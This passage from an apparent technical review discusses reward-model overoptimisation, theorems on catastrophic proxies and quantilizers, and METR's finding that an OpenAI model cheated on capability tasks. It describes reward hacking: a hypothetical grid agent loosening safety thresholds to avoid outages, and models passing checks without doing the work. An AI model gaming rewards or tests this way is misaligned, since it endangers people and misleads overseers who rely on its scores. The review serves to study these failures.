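| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |

Any of these penalties was far better than none. Comparing states as well as actions made a large difference for glucose control, where the KL penalty on actions could not improve on the base policy. The evidence that chi-squared is better than KL is weaker. For the language model, the two differed by less than the spread between runs, and on pandemic policy a KL penalty on states alone scored −10.24, better than either chi-squared version that compared states.

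The table also shows each method at its best penalty strength, which a developer could not identify without the true reward. The theorem's formula for the strength contains r, which depends on the same unknown reward. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found the same problem in methods for domain generalisation.

The remedies for ordinary overfitting carry over in part. More comparisons and larger reward models improve a learned proxy, and penalties and early stopping limit the damage. According to work that Aouad and colleagues cite, combining several reward models also helps but does not eliminate the problem. However, none of these remedies adds an attribute that the proxy omits. They only determine how far training goes before the omission matters.

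Collecting new comparisons during training is closer to the updating that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. People then judge the current policy's answers, including any that earn undeserved reward in a new way. If α and β stayed the same in every round, the formula of Gao and colleagues implies that dividing the same total distance into k rounds would add βd ln k to the final score. They have not tested that assumption, and the formula cannot hold for very short rounds.

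### Two theorems about very capable systems

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines extremely powerful optimisation by considering an agent that knows its environment and exactly maximises a fixed reward. The reward depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent achieves them. For example, an agent that manages a power grid's software might be rewarded for avoiding outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent could prevent many of them by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger them, which would raise the risk of a much larger blackout.

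Their first theorem concerns how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain. Let v be the level of true reward below which they call the result catastrophic. Let ε be the average true reward from optimising a reward function chosen without any information, plus half its standard deviation. Let A be the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. To avoid catastrophe, the number of bits must be at least

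(1/A) × [v log₂(v/ε) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − ε))].

The factor 1/A appears because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be achievable, so the proxy has to rank enough good outcomes that at least one is likely to be achievable.

Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement is prohibitive in practice, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes. An estimate that large depends on extremely small values of ε. With v = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and A = one in a billion, the formula gives about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is easily achievable. To get a terabyte from the bracket alone, ε would have to be about 1/2^(16 trillion).

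The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about any other. Reward models, however, are useful because they generalise from some outcomes to others. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within known clusters of outcomes but none between them. Marklund and colleagues claim that their results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce. This seems too strong, because the theorems need these assumptions as well as a fixed objective. They also leave open whether a system that developers train, freeze and then deploy would behave like the agent in their model.

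Their third theorem concerns weaker optimisation. For any limit on the proxy's information, however low, some proxy and some strength of KL penalty let the agent do better than the best policy chosen without any information. This requires only that some uninformed policies turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't give a way to find the right strength, but it agrees with the experiments on reward models, in which moderate optimisation helped and strong optimisation did harm.

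Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask whether testing a proxy before use can rule out catastrophe, where maximising the proxy drives the true value to its minimum. They first consider a world with finitely many states. For example, a railway controller can set the two switches at a junction in four ways. People rate three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. A proxy that gives the first three the same ratings but rates the crash at 1 is correct for three-quarters of the settings, yet maximising it causes the crash. In general, if people rate no state as perfect, a test can rule out all catastrophic proxies only if a proxy must match people's ratings exactly to pass.

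In a continuous world, the theorem holds for any test, however strict, that tolerates some disagreement on a small share of cases. The proof adds a very narrow spike to the true value function at the worst state. The test will probably miss the spike, but a powerful enough optimiser will find it.

Cross and colleagues also answer a criticism of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, which they attribute to a 2026 review by Neth. The model covers only proxies that omit attributes, but a proxy can include every attribute and still be too simple. Cross and colleagues therefore study proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade the attributes off at different rates. They call a state efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. Such a proxy can bring the true value down to a given level if and only if some efficient state has a true value that low.

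In the example of a and b, a proxy that includes both attributes but badly distorts their weights can do as much harm as one that leaves b out. Maximising 99 ln a + ln b leads to (9.9, 0.1), the same bad state as maximising a alone. A proxy with roughly correct weights does little harm. Maximising 2 ln a + ln b leads to about (6.7, 3.3), where utility is 3.10, close to the best possible 3.22.

Cross and colleagues state that these theorems establish that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. It would be odd for training to produce a narrow spike at exactly the worst state, and a system with limited optimisation would be unlikely to find one. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top share q of options instead of always taking the best. If spikes make up one option in a billion and q is 1 per cent, the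 chance of picking a spike is at most one in 10 million.

### Cheating on capability tests

Current systems give a simpler example of an omitted condition. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores runs in which the model cheated. Giving credit for those runs raises the figure. METR does not regard the measurements as robust and considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

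The scoring rule changes the result by a factor of at least 24, so it matters more here than most differences between models. Checking only whether a task ends in the required state doesn't test whether the model did the work. Adding more tasks with the same check would make the estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't test this. If a developer used the check as a reward, training would also make successful cheating more common.
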